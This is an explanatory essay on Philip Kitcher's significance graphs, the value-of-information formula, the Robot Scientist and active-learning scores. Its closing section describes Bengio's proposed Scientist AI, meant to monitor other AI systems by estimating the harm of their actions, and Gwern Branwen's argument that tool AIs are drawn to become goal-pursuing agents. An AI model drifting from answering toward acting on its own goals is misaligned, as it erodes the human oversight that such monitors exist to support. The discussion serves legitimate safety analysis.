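# Derived significance in Kitcher's significance graphs, and whether the choice of subproblems can be left to a mechanical process

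## How a research question inherits significance

Scientific significance is the importance of a question, finding or instrument to inquiry, as distinct from the truth of a statement or the strength of the evidence for it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher gives an influential account of it in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). On his account, most research questions matter only because an answer would help with some other question or practical aim that people already care about, and that other question may owe its own importance to a further one. Derived significance is the importance an item has only through such connections. Kitcher represents the connections in a diagram called a significance graph.

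The account bears on how researchers decide what to work on. People who run a laboratory or a mathematical project usually start from a top-level goal, either a question or a practical aim. They then pick subproblems, which are the intermediate questions, experiments and lemmas (auxiliary results that help to prove a theorem) that they pursue for the sake of the goal. To pick well, they must judge which subproblems inherit importance from the goal, and how much. Computer programs now make some of these choices, so it matters in practice how far such judgments can follow rules.

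### Why truth is not enough

Kitcher argues that telling science to seek truth has no content until somebody asks a question. In his 2004 essay "The Ends of the Sciences", discussed in Tietz's *One Goal for All the Sciences?*, he calls the slogan "Seek truth!" "plainly incomplete" and thinks "Understand nature!" no better. There are also far too many truths to pursue them all. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, notes that there are infinitely many true statements about the contents and arrangement of an office over time. Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, imagines a research programme that counts how often the letter "e" occurs in a university library. It could use sophisticated methods and reach the correct total, and most people would still regard it as a waste of effort.

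Kitcher explains what is missing by comparing science with map-making, and Brown illustrates the comparison with three maps. A topographic map shows changes in elevation and is of little use for getting across a city. An electoral map shows districts and votes but leaves out roads and rivers. A subway map distorts the geography, sometimes to the point of dropping north and south, but passengers can still find their way by it. Each map is accurate or inaccurate about the things it depicts, but its purpose determines which things it depicts and how precisely. Kitcher denies that there could be an "ideal atlas" to serve every purpose. Brown adds that only the territory itself would be rich enough, and the territory is not a map. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, concludes that a good map has to conform to the region it covers, but the people who use it decide what conforming requires. He therefore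 remains a realist about truth, holding that the world determines whether an answer is correct, even though its worth depends on human interests.

A truth is not significant merely because it helps people discover more truths. Magnus shows that defining significance this way, to avoid mentioning anybody's interests, leads to a regress. Making it easier to catalogue trivia, for example, does not make a truth significant. Helping with further discoveries confers significance only if those discoveries are themselves significant, and the same condition then applies to them. Unless the chain ends in something that matters for another reason, none of the truths in it are significant.

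Counting truths does not fix the proposal, because most inquiries could lead to infinitely many truths, so none of them leads to more than the others. Even without counting, we can say that a body of truths is worth less than a larger body that contains it. But distinct theories are hardly ever related in this way, and when they are, the comparison does not show how much the extra knowledge is worth. Kitcher also questions the grander aims that philosophers have assigned to science, such as finding the laws of nature or giving a unified account of the world. He asks of each, in words that Brown quotes, "What would be so valuable about gaining that?" Apart from practical and religious answers, he finds little to say in favor of these aims.

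### What the graph contains

A directed graph, in mathematics, is a set of points with arrows between some of them. In Kitcher's version, the points stand for questions that workers in a field address, claims they make, pieces of equipment, techniques and parts of the natural world. Brown's summary of the same chapter adds practical goals. An arrow, or link, runs from one item to another that inherits significance from it. The arrow therefore runs from a large question to a detail, even though a finding about the detail helps to answer the large question.

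Kitcher's example comes from developmental biology, where biologists want to know how organisms develop. The mechanisms of cell division get their significance from that question, and the question of how cells switch genes off gets its significance from those mechanisms. He calls the example "extremely partial" and constructs another graph that shares some of its items. A graph for a whole field will look different from a graph around a single discovery, and in his view both can be right. Magnus takes this as a reason to treat the graph as a way of showing how some questions get their significance from others, not as a thing in its own right.

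The links are of several kinds. A technical question may be part of a larger one, so that people must answer it to answer the larger one. Data may matter as evidence for a claim, and an experiment may matter because a comprehensive theory suggests it. Techniques inherit significance from the questions they allow people to tackle. So do instruments. The superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator for which American physicists failed to obtain public money, mattered to them because it might reveal the Higgs boson, which mattered because of a theory about the ultimate constituents of matter. Materials can inherit significance too. A type of cell can become interesting to people who clone animals merely because it is a good source of nuclei. These links rest on different sorts of knowledge. The wording of two questions may make it plain that one is part of the other, whereas the claim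 that a cell type is useful is empirical and could turn out to be false.

Kitcher wants each significance graph to make explicit "what workers in the field know at the time", so the arrows record connections that people then have reason to believe in. Magnus considers drawing the connections that really hold instead, including those that nobody has noticed, and concludes that this would defeat the graph's purpose. The graph is there to help people decide what to investigate, and they often need to find out whether one thing bears on another. People who already had the true graph would never choose to do the research that reveals its arrows.

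Kitcher writes that the connections in a significance graph "seem to radiate in many different directions", rather than fanning out downwards from a few grand theoretical questions to a mass of particular results. Much of science deals with narrow questions that do not descend from any general law, and practical concerns cut across theoretical ones. He describes a chemist who works on the structure of a molecule simply because the problem is fascinating. Scientists first noticed the molecule, however, because earlier investigators wanted a cheap way to calm the public about conditions in mines. Other chemists now study it in the hope of speeding up an industrial process. A past practical aim has shaped what looks today like a purely theoretical question, and the answer may in turn be put to a practical use that does not interest the chemist.

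### Where the chains begin

An item with no arrow pointing to it must matter for some reason other than inheritance. These items are the sources, and they stop the regress. Kitcher recognises two kinds of source.

Practical aims are the easier source of significance to accept. Magnus gives the example of techniques for getting the greatest yield from a nuclear warhead. These are not interesting in themselves, and people study them for military reasons, or for commercial ones when a military is paying. If practical aims were the only source, though, a truth would matter only to the extent that it gave people control over nature, and Magnus calls that view a crude kind of pragmatism.

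Kitcher avoids that result by adding natural curiosity. Some broad questions strike people as worth answering apart from any use, such as how living things function and grow, what the past was like, and what is out there in the night sky. Because of their capacities and the cultures they grow up in, people find certain aspects of nature surprising or salient. Kitcher writes that "epistemic significance flows into the sciences" from the broad questions they then ask. Epistemic significance is the importance of knowing something, as opposed to the importance of using that knowledge. Magnus gives the example of dinosaurs, whose fossils may help geologists date rocks, and so help mining companies, but a child looking up at a *Tyrannosaurus* in a museum is not thinking of these uses.

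Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout hold instead that truth about the basic structure of the world is objectively valuable in itself, so physicists had good reason to look for the Higgs boson whether or not anything practical came of it. Magnus objects that they don't argue that these reasons are objective, or explain why the reasons should favour such an esoteric search. Kitcher once believed in objective reasons of this sort, but he now holds that any claim about significance has to specify the people for whom something is significant.

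### Syphilis and a cloned sheep

Before anyone had found the bacillus that causes syphilis, researchers studied how its occurrence varied with climate and season. Magnus takes this episode from Ludwik Fleck's history of syphilis research and turns it into a graph of four questions. The questions of what causes syphilis and how doctors can treat it are important because of a the source question, how to maintain human health. The question about climate and season inherits its importance from those two, because a pattern in the cases might have given a clue to the cause and perhaps to a treatment.

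When researchers discovered the bacillus, the arrows to the question about climate and season disappeared. That question no longer mattered, and questions about the bacillus became important instead. The earlier findings were still true, and people wanted to be healthy as much as before. The discovery changed only what investigators could reasonably believe about how to find an explanation and a cure.

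Jeremy Simon argued that Kitcher's account has an absurd consequence in such cases. If science aims at significant truth, and significance depends on the community, then a change in distant parts of the community could turn a scientific project into an unscientific one. Magnus pictures an epidemiologist who is still collecting figures on syphilis in the tropics when somebody half a world away identifies the microbe. Simon's argument implies that the epidemiologist is no longer doing science. Magnus answers that people use the word "scientific" to draw several contrasts. The work is still science rather than pseudoscience, and it may still be good science rather than shoddy science, so losing its significance has only made it trivial.

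The syphilis graph is simple because it has a single source, and the question about climate and season is either linked to it or not. Nobody needs to weigh competing claims on resources. Dolly, the sheep that researchers in Scotland cloned from an adult cell, is a harder case. Kitcher traces Dolly's significance partly to broad questions about how organisms develop and partly to hopes for agriculture and medicine. The experiments that followed draw their significance from both. Asking whether some mammals are easier to clone than others, or which cells are the best donors of nuclei, satisfies investigators' curiosity and may also help farmers.

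Kitcher uses the case to argue against separating basic from applied research. He imagines a row of researchers who all work on cloning. An embryologist at one end cares only about how cells become specialised, a breeder at the other wants a better pig, and each person in between gives the two aims a slightly different weight. No point in the row separates science from technology. He thinks the extremes are still worth distinguishing, but by the researchers' aims rather than by how their experiments are labelled.

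Choosing subproblems is difficult when research serves both curiosity and practical goals. Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two experiments. The first would probably reveal more about embryos, and the second would probably be more useful to breeders. The graph has arrows to both but gives the arrows no weights, so it does not settle which experiment to run. Kitcher finds the same difficulty in the most abstract parts of physics, where practical consequences are too remote to count. Because equipment, time and talent are limited, physicists who use them to seek a unified theory of the fundamental forces presuppose that answering those questions is worth more than other things that they, or others, might have done. Even harmless research may be unjustified because of the good that its practitioners leave undone. Kitcher concludes that judging a line of inquiry always involves weighing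 practical goals against ways of satisfying curiosity.

### What Kitcher had thought before

In *The Advancement of Science* (1993), Kitcher traced significance to a single aim, uncovering the structure of nature, which he took to be the aim of every field in every period. Only later did he let people supply the sources of significance. He already held in 1993 that science aims at significant truth, and that questions, experiments and instruments can derive their significance from a larger aim. *The Social Organisation of Science as a Question for Philosophy of Science* (Eigi, 2016) describes this earlier position in detail. Scientists made conceptual progress by adjusting their categories to fit natural kinds, the divisions that exist in the world whether or not anyone notices them. They made explanatory progress by correcting and extending their general patterns of explanation, which improved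 their understanding of what depends on what. Kitcher left practical aims out of the account. To deal with them he would have needed a general theory of human flourishing, which he put off until later.

By 2001 Kitcher had given up the single aim. One reason, on Eigi's reconstruction, is that he no longer believed in a privileged set of natural divisions. Different concepts of species are useful to biologists with different interests. Even the concept of a chemical element, which seems to have no alternative, has its place in science partly because people wanted a systematic explanation of certain visible features of things. Kitcher compared the scientist to a sculptor, who works with a real block of stone but could carve endlessly many statues from it.

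Another reason for the change was the failure of the unity of science, the idea that the special sciences reduce to physics and so form one structure. Kitcher had criticised such reduction as early as 1984, and in 2001 he applied the criticism to significance. If the sciences formed one structure, a truth's place in it might measure its importance. But much of biology and psychology is hard to translate into physical terms, and a translation can miss what people want to understand. Brown repeats Kitcher's example of a trend in the numbers of boys and girls born. An account of the physics and chemistry behind all the births would not make the trend any clearer, but an account in terms of selection pressure would. Without a single structure, there may be endlessly many local systems of laws, and nothing in nature determines which of them matter. Eigi adds a motive from outside philosophy, saying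 that Kitcher's work on the social and ethical consequences of the Human Genome Project played a large part in the change.

In *The Third Way*, Kitcher names his own 1993 book as perhaps the most egregious example of a mistaken belief in one true account of nature. He also describes the idea that significance is a matter of natural kinds and unifying principles as "suspect." Longino (2002), in *Science and the Common Good*, likewise identifies Kitcher's rejection of any single standard of significance as the main departure from his earlier views.

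After the change, items still inherit significance, but from a different source. If the structure of nature were the only source, someone who knew enough about nature could in principle work out which questions matter without consulting anyone's wishes. But if the sources are human aims and curiosity, someone has to make a value judgement at least once, at the head of the graph.

### The dispute over natural curiosity

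Brown thinks that natural curiosity is "a weak peg on which to hang the significance of science". Kitcher dismissed laws and unification because their defenders could not say what would be so valuable about having them. Brown argues that Kitcher has little to say about the value of the objects of curiosity either, and that if he may reply that the doubter is simply dull, the defenders of laws may say the same. Curiosity is also a feeling, and Brown expects practical needs to overwhelm it whenever the two compete.

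Brown also doubts that people are curious about the same things. The microbiologist and Nobel laureate Salvador Luria admitted that he lacked enthusiasm for the big problems of the universe. If the questions that excite physicists excite hardly anyone else, either physics loses much of its standing or physicists alone get to judge its worth. Giving physicists that privilege is hard to reconcile with Kitcher's wish to make research answer to the public.

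Magnus is more sympathetic, and accepts that curiosity makes some questions matter to actual people. He sees a difficulty in Kitcher's ideal of well-ordered science, the research that a well-informed public would choose if its members respected one another's aims. The thought experiment works fairly well for practical matters. Someone who eats bananas and learns from farmers about banana blight will see that it is a problem. But what people become curious about depends on their personal history, the order in which they hear about things and even, as teachers know, whether a class meets before or after lunch. Kitcher's thought experiment doesn't specify these circumstances, so there is no fact about which questions would make the participants curious, and it yields no definite programme of basic research.

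Kitcher concedes that people differ in what surprises them, but says that in ordinary life they accept these differences only within limits. They think something is wrong with a person who is obsessed with trifles, and also with one whom nothing interests. These judgments presuppose an idea of healthy curiosity, and Kitcher's answer relies on nothing stronger. He admits that the answer will disappoint anyone who expected a grand theory.

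The appeal to curiosity deals with part of Brown's complaint. The aims that Kitcher rejected were proposed as goals for every inquirer, and people can reasonably ask for a justification of a claim that strong. Curiosity has to matter only to the people who feel it. The appeal doesn't resolve Luria's case, however. He was indifferent to cosmology without being dull or obsessed with trifles, and a practice that tolerates both him and the cosmologists doesn't help decide which of them to fund.

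In later work Kitcher relies less on curiosity. Kitcher (2013), in *Toward a Pragmatist Philosophy of Science*, warns that researchers who see themselves as satisfying "disinterested curiosity" may drift into questions with no bearing on human well-being, and he equates the significant questions with those that well-ordered science would select. Kitcher (2022), in *Scientific Progress and the Search for Truth*, defends pure research partly by arguing that practical success often depends on studies with no practical payoff of their own. On this defence, much of the research that curiosity alone had seemed to justify has derived significance.

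### From the sources to everything below them

All of this is consistent with the idea that, once people have fixed the sources, the rest is a technical matter. Magnus describes such a procedure, in which the public chooses the concerns that count as significant in themselves, and experts then use the best available science to determine which projects would inherit significance from them. The experts supply facts about what leads to what, but no values. The syphilis graph fits this description well, but Dolly less so. Brown, who would begin from the practices that a problem disrupts, denies that links to a source are enough to make a question significant. If people set the sources, can a person or a machine work out everything below them mechanically, by a rule that needs no further value judgement?

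## The view that subproblems can be ranked by calculation

The view that subproblems can be ranked by calculation builds on an ideal procedure for setting a research agenda, which Kitcher describes in two chapters of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, "Organizing Inquiry" and "Well-Ordered Science". The procedure centres on a calculation. On this view, people only have to say what they want from research and how much they want each thing. The importance of every subproblem then follows from probabilities, payoffs and costs, so anyone who starts from the same figures will arrive at the same ranking.

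### Kitcher's ideal procedure

Kitcher first rejects the idea that science should pursue whatever projects would win a majority vote. People often vote on impulse or in ignorance, so a few fashionable topics would crowd out work of great scientific interest. His model is instead a family deciding how to spend a free evening together. They tell one another what they would like to do, how much they want to do it and why, then settle on a plan that a vote at the start might never have produced.

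In the procedure, imaginary deliberators represent the range of outlooks in a society. They first study significance graphs, which show what a piece of research might lead to, and revise their wishes accordingly. They then explain those wishes to one another and revise them again, because each accepts that the others also have a claim to get what they want. They end up with a weighted list of outcomes they would like research to bring about. If they cannot agree, they vote.

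Experts then estimate the probability that each project will deliver outcomes on the list. The deliberators find these experts by deferring first to people they trust on science in general, who point them to others on a particular field, who in turn point them to others on a subfield. Anyone with a personal stake in the project drops out.

An arbitrator, who also has no stake in the result, calculates the expected utility of each project by multiplying the weight of each outcome by its probability and adding up the products. For every possible budget, the arbitrator considers the ways of dividing resources among projects, rules out those that break the moral limits the deliberators have agreed on, and picks the division with the highest expected utility.

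Ranking subproblems by calculation settles the kind of choice that a significance graph leaves open. Suppose a laboratory can run only one of two cloning experiments, and the deliberators give a weight of 10 to understanding how cells become specialised and a weight of 6 to a better pig. The first experiment has a probability of 0.3 of delivering the understanding and 0.1 of delivering the pig, so it scores 3.6 (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 6). The second has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so it scores 4 and is chosen. If the deliberators had given the pig a weight of only 4, the first experiment would have been chosen, with a score of 3.4 against 3. Nobody in the laboratory has to judge how much each goal matters, because the deliberators have already done so.

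The arbitrator compares whole divisions of resources instead of single projects. Kitcher shows why this matters with a story about his family's dog, which got out a few hours before dusk, when coyotes become active. It might have taken either of two routes. Had all four members of the family searched the likelier one together, they would probably have wasted much of their effort. In the same way, chemists who want the structure of a molecule, and who have one dependable method and one risky one, do best to try both if there are enough of them. What another chemist adds to a method depends on how many already use it. (Some questions are also worth answering only together, which a ranking of single questions would miss.)

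Jeremy Simon interpreted Kitcher as saying that the ideal deliberation produces the community's significance graph. Magnus prefers a reading in which the deliberators choose only the sources and the experts draw the arrows. Public enthusiasm for astrology, for example, could not make a horoscope evidence about the cause of a disease.

Magnus also notes that the graph behind an agenda can't be inferred from the agenda itself. A decision to clone sheep might rest on links to developmental biology, on hopes for ranching, on a plain interest in sheep or on some mixture of these. The arbitrator can decide from the total score alone, but anyone who later updates the decision also needs the separate links, since a discovery may remove one and leave the others intact.

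The deliberators, not the arbitrator, make the final choice of a budget and of the agenda to follow at that budget, by consensus if they can and by majority vote if they can't. A defender of calculation can easily accept that they choose the budget, because how much a society should spend on research rather than on other things is a question about its aims, which nobody claimed to calculate. The vote on the agenda is harder to accept, because Kitcher allows that the arbitrator may hand over several agendas that "cannot be decisively ranked", and the deliberators then choose among them by vote.

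Kitcher states the arbitrator's rule exactly only for the case in which the experts supply a single probability for each outcome. They may instead disagree, or feel able to give only a range, and the public may disagree about who the experts are. The arbitrator then receives a record of which groups gave which verdicts and how much support each group has, and looks for the agendas that best fit the majority view among those whom people most often regard as experts. Kitcher says in a footnote that there are several formal ways to treat this problem, but he supposes that the arbitrator proceeds as disinterested, intelligent and reasonable people do when experts diverge. The arbitrator therefore relies on judgement at a stage that was supposed to be arithmetic. A formal rule could replace that judgement, but somebody would have to choose the rule, and the list of weighted aims does not determine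 which one.

Kitcher also doubts that anyone could calculate the best organisation for science as a whole. The dog and molecule cases are manageable because each has one definite goal. To optimise all of inquiry, people would need to know how often each kind of research problem comes up and how well each method works on it, and they might already have to know most of what they hoped to discover. Ideas about what is significant also change along the way. Kitcher therefore uses the procedure as a standard for judging real institutions, which do well if they produce roughly the agenda it would have selected. A defender of calculation can give up on optimising science as a whole and keep the claim about single goals, which is the claim that matters for a laboratory or a mathematician with one main question.

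### What an answer is worth

The deliberators can assign a weight to a goal such as a better pig, but they can hardly do so for the growth of a yeast mutant in a dish, which interests them only for what it may reveal about something else. To rank subproblems, the arbitrator needs a way to derive their weights from the weights of the goals they serve.

Decision theory supplies one, the value of information. It is the gain in expected payoff from learning an answer before acting, compared with acting without it. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, credits the first published definition to the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in 1931, and uses it to study when people should start an inquiry and when they should stop. In symbols:

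value of information = Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ given Eₖ) − maxⱼ EU(Aⱼ)

Here E₁, E₂ and so on are the possible answers, A₁, A₂ and so on are the available actions, and EU stands for expected payoff. For each possible answer, one finds the action with the highest expected payoff given that answer. One then averages these payoffs, weighting each by the probability of its answer, and subtracts the expected payoff of the best action on present knowledge.

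The syphilis case shows how the formula assigns a number to a link. Suppose that, before anyone has found the bacillus, a health authority must choose between two programmes, and that it gives a microbial cause a probability of 0.5. Programme A targets a microbe, and is worth 100 if a microbe causes the disease and nothing otherwise. Programme B relieves symptoms and is worth 60 either way. These figures are invented. On present knowledge, programme A has an expected value of 50, so the authority would choose B.

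If the authority could first learn the cause, it would choose A in the microbial case and B in the other. Its expected payoff would be half of 100 plus half of 60, which is 80. Learning the cause is therefore worth 20.

Now consider whether cases vary with the season. Suppose the probability that they do is 0.8 if the cause is microbial and 0.4 if not, which makes 0.6 overall. If the study finds a seasonal pattern, the probability of a microbe rises to two-thirds, and programme A, with an expected payoff of about 67, becomes the better choice. If it finds no pattern, the probability falls to a quarter and the authority stays with programme B. The table splits each programme's expected payoff by the result of the seasonal study.

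| | Cases vary | Cases do not vary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Programme B | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Better programme for each finding | 40 | 24 | 64 |

Without the study, the authority has to pick one row and gets 60 from the better one. With the study, it can pick the larger number in each column, for a total of 64, so the seasonal question is worth 4.

Once somebody finds the microbe, the probability of a microbial cause is 1. The authority will then choose programme A whatever the seasonal figures show, so the value of the seasonal question falls to 0. This matches what happened to the arrow in Magnus's graph. Unlike the graph, the calculation also shows how strong the arrow was while it lasted.

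It also sets an upper limit on inherited importance. Hosiasson proved that, when information is free, a more informative inquiry is never worth less to an ideal agent than a less informative one. So learning both the cause and the seasonal pattern must be worth at least as much as learning the pattern alone. But the pattern adds nothing for someone who knows the cause, so learning both is worth 20, the same as learning the cause alone, and no study of the seasons can be worth more than that in this decision.

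In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never lowers an ideal agent's expected payoff. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes the puzzle that prompted it, which came from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Someone betting on a horse called Eclipse could work out its chances from the jockey's name alone, or from the name and much other relevant information. On the theory of probability that Ayer was attacking, each figure is correct relative to its evidence, so he asked why anyone should prefer the second. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result before Good, in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson, who knew some of Ramsey's other work, had argued along the same lines in print.

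Good's proof rests on an inequality that the table already illustrates. Let f(j, k) be the part of action j's expected payoff that comes from cases in which the answer is k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the expected payoff for someone who waits for the answer before choosing, and the right side is the expected payoff for someone who must choose the same action whatever the answer. The person who waits can always do what the other would have done, so their expected payoff cannot be lower. Pettigrew's condition for it to be strictly higher is that the agent thinks the answer might show that the action they would otherwise have taken is no longer the best.

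The result is about expected value, so a true answer can still do harm. In the syphilis example, there is a probability of 0.2 that the cause is not microbial but cases still vary with the season. The authority would then switch to programme A and lose 60. There is also a probability of 0.4 that it switches correctly and gains 40. The expected gain is therefore 16 and the expected loss 12, so the study is worth 4.

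An ideal agent in this sense has to meet several conditions. It maximises expected payoff, and it revises its probabilities by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities that it previously held on the supposition that the evidence was true. The possible answers must be true when received, and exactly one of them must hold in each case. Pettigrew shows what can happen when possible answers overlap. Imagine four equally probable states arranged in a ring and numbered 1 to 4, and an instrument that rules out only the state opposite the true one. If the true state is 1, the learner is left with 4, 1 and 2, and so thinks an even number more likely. If the true state is even, the learner leans towards odd. Offered a bet that wins 4 or loses 6, the learner accepts and loses every time, while somebody who never consulted the instrument would have turned the bet down. (The example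 supposes that the learner does not work backwards from the reading to the one state that could have produced it.)

Good's theorem also requires the agent to have single probabilities, but Kitcher's experts may offer only ranges. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing theories of how such agents should decide. In the syphilis example, if the experts say only that the probability of a microbial cause lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the seasonal question is worth nothing at the lower end and 9.6 at the upper end. An arbitrator comparing it with another question worth 5 could not tell from these figures which ranks higher.

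Good's theorem also concerns information that costs nothing. Otherwise, the cost must be subtracted from the information's value. The seasonal study would be worth doing if it cost 3 on the same scale, but not if it cost 5. However, the calculation uses existing costs, and Kitcher describes how these may perpetuate a past injustice. Suppose researchers developed a contraceptive pill for women when most women would have preferred one for men. The head start makes the female pill cheaper and safer than a male pill would be, even if both now receive equal funding, and women may keep choosing it for that reason. Kitcher offers this as a possibility that sociologists would have to check. If it is right, the calculation can be correct at every step and still leave women without the option most of them wanted.

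### The Robot Scientist

By 2004, scientists had built a machine that put part of this idea into practice. *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (King et al., 2004) describes the Robot Scientist, a computer program that chose its own experiments and was connected to laboratory equipment. The program had a model of the chain of reactions by which baker's yeast makes certain amino acids, and had to work out which genes encode the enzymes that carry out the steps. Biologists already knew the answers, so they could check its results.

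The machine used strains of yeast that each lacked one gene. Some of these strains cannot grow on a basic medium but recover when given a chemical from further along the chain. Craven (2009), in *Refining Metabolic Network Models in the Robot Scientist Project*, gives the example of a strain that grows with prephenate but not with chorismate, which suggests that the missing gene encodes the enzyme that turns chorismate into prephenate.

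Each experiment divides the remaining hypotheses into those that predict growth and those that don't, much as a yes-or-no question divides the faces in a game of Guess Who. The program looked for the cheapest way of getting down to one hypothesis. If H is the set of remaining hypotheses and T the set of available experiments, the expected cost of finishing the job is

EC(H, T) = minₜ [Cₜ + p(t) × EC(H₊, T − t) + (1 − p(t)) × EC(H₋, T − t)]

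Here Cₜ is the price of experiment t and p(t) the probability of a positive result. H₊ and H₋ are the hypotheses that would survive a positive and a negative result, and the cost is zero when only one hypothesis is left. Many other methods minimise the number of experiments, which *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design* treats as the special case where every experiment has the same price.

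The formula refers to itself because the cost of each step depends on the best choice at every later step. Craven explains that finding the cheapest sequence is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The program instead estimated the remaining cost by multiplying the average price of the remaining experiments by an estimate of how many it would still need. It based that number on the entropy of the surviving hypotheses, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Entropy is roughly the number of well-chosen yes-or-no questions needed to remove the uncertainty.

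Aberystwyth University's *Proof of Principle Experiments* describes the trial, in which the robot had eight yeast strains and nine chemicals. The most expensive chemical cost more than 900 times as much as the cheapest. Researchers limited the robot to adding one or two chemicals at a time, which left 360 possible experiments. Running all of them would have taken more than 180 days. Simulations had suggested that five rounds, or ten days, would solve most of the strains, so the researchers stopped after five. They compared the program's rule with choosing experiments at random and with always choosing the cheapest one left.

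King and colleagues report that following the rule cost about a third as much as the cheapest-first strategy and about a hundredth as much as random choice. They also gave the task to nine graduate computer scientists and biologists. According to the passage that Craven quotes, the robot and the best of them did not differ significantly in the number of rounds needed to reach a given accuracy.

This is good evidence that a fixed rule can work out the derived significance of an experiment. Nobody told the robot which growth test mattered, and it did as well as people with relevant training. But the problem was small and tidy, and people had supplied the reaction chain, the list of experiments, the prices and the chemicals. For five of the eight strains, the robot could at best narrow the answer to a group of enzymes, because it lacked the chemicals needed to tell them apart. A person might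 have decided to order one of those chemicals next, but the formula could only rank the experiments already on its list.

The researchers then built a larger robot, Adam, and gave it an unsolved problem. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* describes how Adam looked for the genes behind enzymes that were known to exist in yeast but had not been traced to any gene. It proposed candidate genes by comparing their sequences with genes of known function in other organisms. Craven reports that in the work the team published in 2009, the model covered about 1,200 genes and Adam took more than 6.6 million measurements. Adam examined 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 hypotheses for which there had been no earlier evidence.

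In *Boolean matrix logic programming for active learning of gene functions*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2025) applied the same cost rule to a model of the bacterium *E. coli* with 1,515 genes and 2,719 reactions. They hid some of the known gene functions and had the program recover them. It needed 3 experiments, compared with 25 for random choice, and spent a tenth as much on chemicals. In a harder test involving two enzymes that can do the same job, it found the answer with 20 experiments, while random choice had not found it after 64. The experimental results came from the model and not from living bacteria, so the comparison shows how well the rule works when the model is right.

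Ai and colleagues also prove a bound on how much a program can save by choosing its examples. The saving depends on how evenly the available experiments split the hypotheses. If each experiment could rule out only a small fraction of them, careful choice would do little better than chance. The rule therefore succeeds partly because a single growth test in yeast or bacteria can eliminate many hypotheses.

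### Information about the wrong thing

The Robot Scientist treated every difference between its hypotheses as worth settling, which was reasonable because the goal was to find the one correct hypothesis. In most research, only some differences matter to the goal, and a program that merely collects as much information as it can may spend its whole budget on differences that don't matter.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) shows how badly ranking by calculation can go. The paper is about active learning, in which a program chooses the examples that people will label for it, because labels are expensive. A standard score, called BALD, measures how much an example's label should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, the adjustable quantities that determine its predictions. The score doesn't depend on which predictions people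 want from the model.

An extreme case proves the point. A program has to learn an unknown curve, and people care only about its height between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. Under the model, heights at nearby points are closely related and heights at distant points are almost independent. The program measures the curve at the points M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M². Each measurement reveals something new because these points are far from one another, so the total information gain grows without limit as M grows. But the points also move farther from the interval between 0 and 1, and the information gained about that interval shrinks to zero.

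The proposed replacement is the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. It scores an example by how much its label should reduce uncertainty about the model's answer on a randomly drawn target case, which somebody has to specify by saying what the model is for. In symbols,

EPIG(x) = E[H(y\* given x\*) − H(y\* given x\*, x, y)]

where x is the candidate example and y its label, x\* is a target case and y\* the answer to it, H is entropy, and E is an average over target cases and possible labels.

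Bickford Smith and colleagues first compared the methods on an artificial task with two classes of points and a pool of 100,000 unlabelled examples. Each method requested labels until it had 50, and they ran each one 100 times. BALD did much worse than choosing examples at random, because it chose points at the far edges of the pool. It did even worse with larger pools, because they contain more unusual points. On three standard datasets, of telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings, EPIG did as well as BALD or better with a limit of 300 labels.

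Other experiments used images of handwritten digits. In one, the model only had to tell 1s from 7s, although the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. EPIG's advantage was greatest here, where most of the pool had little to do with the task. It still performed well when it drew its target cases from the whole pool, so a rough description of the goal was enough in this instance.

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that people cannot simply remove the irrelevant examples beforehand, because it is often hard to tell which ones are irrelevant. An example may look unlike any target case and still share features with one, so that the model can learn a good deal about the target from the example's label. This is a small-scale case of derived significance, and the program calculates it.

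The experiments support the view that subproblems can be ranked by calculation, but only in part. They show that a program can find indirect relevance that people would struggle to spot, but also that information doesn't amount to importance until somebody has said what it should be about. This second result is a numerical version of Kitcher's objection to "Seek truth!"

A study can reduce uncertainty about the right target and still have no value. In the syphilis example, the seasonal study removes about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the cause. If programme B had a payoff of 70 instead of 60, the study would still remove 0.12 bits, but it would have no value because the authority would now choose B whatever the result. Even a seasonal pattern would raise the expected payoff of A only to 67. A method like EPIG would give the study the same score in both cases, because the score depends only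 on uncertainty about the target. To rank questions as the view requires, a program needs the payoffs as well as the target.

### Scientist AI and the choice of what to compute

The Robot Scientist was limited to one small part of yeast biology, but a more recent proposal would supply probabilities on almost any subject. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a system called Scientist AI. One component would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, attaching a probability to each answer. The system would have no goals of its own and would not act in the world. Bengio and colleagues want it to speed up researchers' work and to check other AI systems by estimating the probability that a proposed action would do harm. Bengio founded the nonprofit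 LawZero in 2025 to develop the design.

A system of this kind could do the work of the experts in Kitcher's procedure. People would supply the aims, the weights and the moral limits. The system would estimate how likely each experiment was to give each result, and the value-of-information formula would produce the ranking. A laboratory could then decide whether to follow it. Bengio and colleagues favour such systems for safety, because they think the worst dangers come from capable systems that pursue goals. Using one to choose subproblems would also leave the value judgements with the people who supply the aims, weights and limits.

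The essayist Gwern Branwen had already raised a difficulty for proposals like this in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). A tool AI, in Branwen's sense, only gives people answers, while an agent AI takes actions to reach a goal. Branwen argues that this distinction is hard to maintain, because a system has to choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which experiments to request. These choices are actions too, and a system that learns to make them well will outperform one that does not. Competing developers will therefore be drawn towards agents. Scientist AI could not examine every possible theory, so it too would have to choose how to use its computing time, and that choice would affect its answers.

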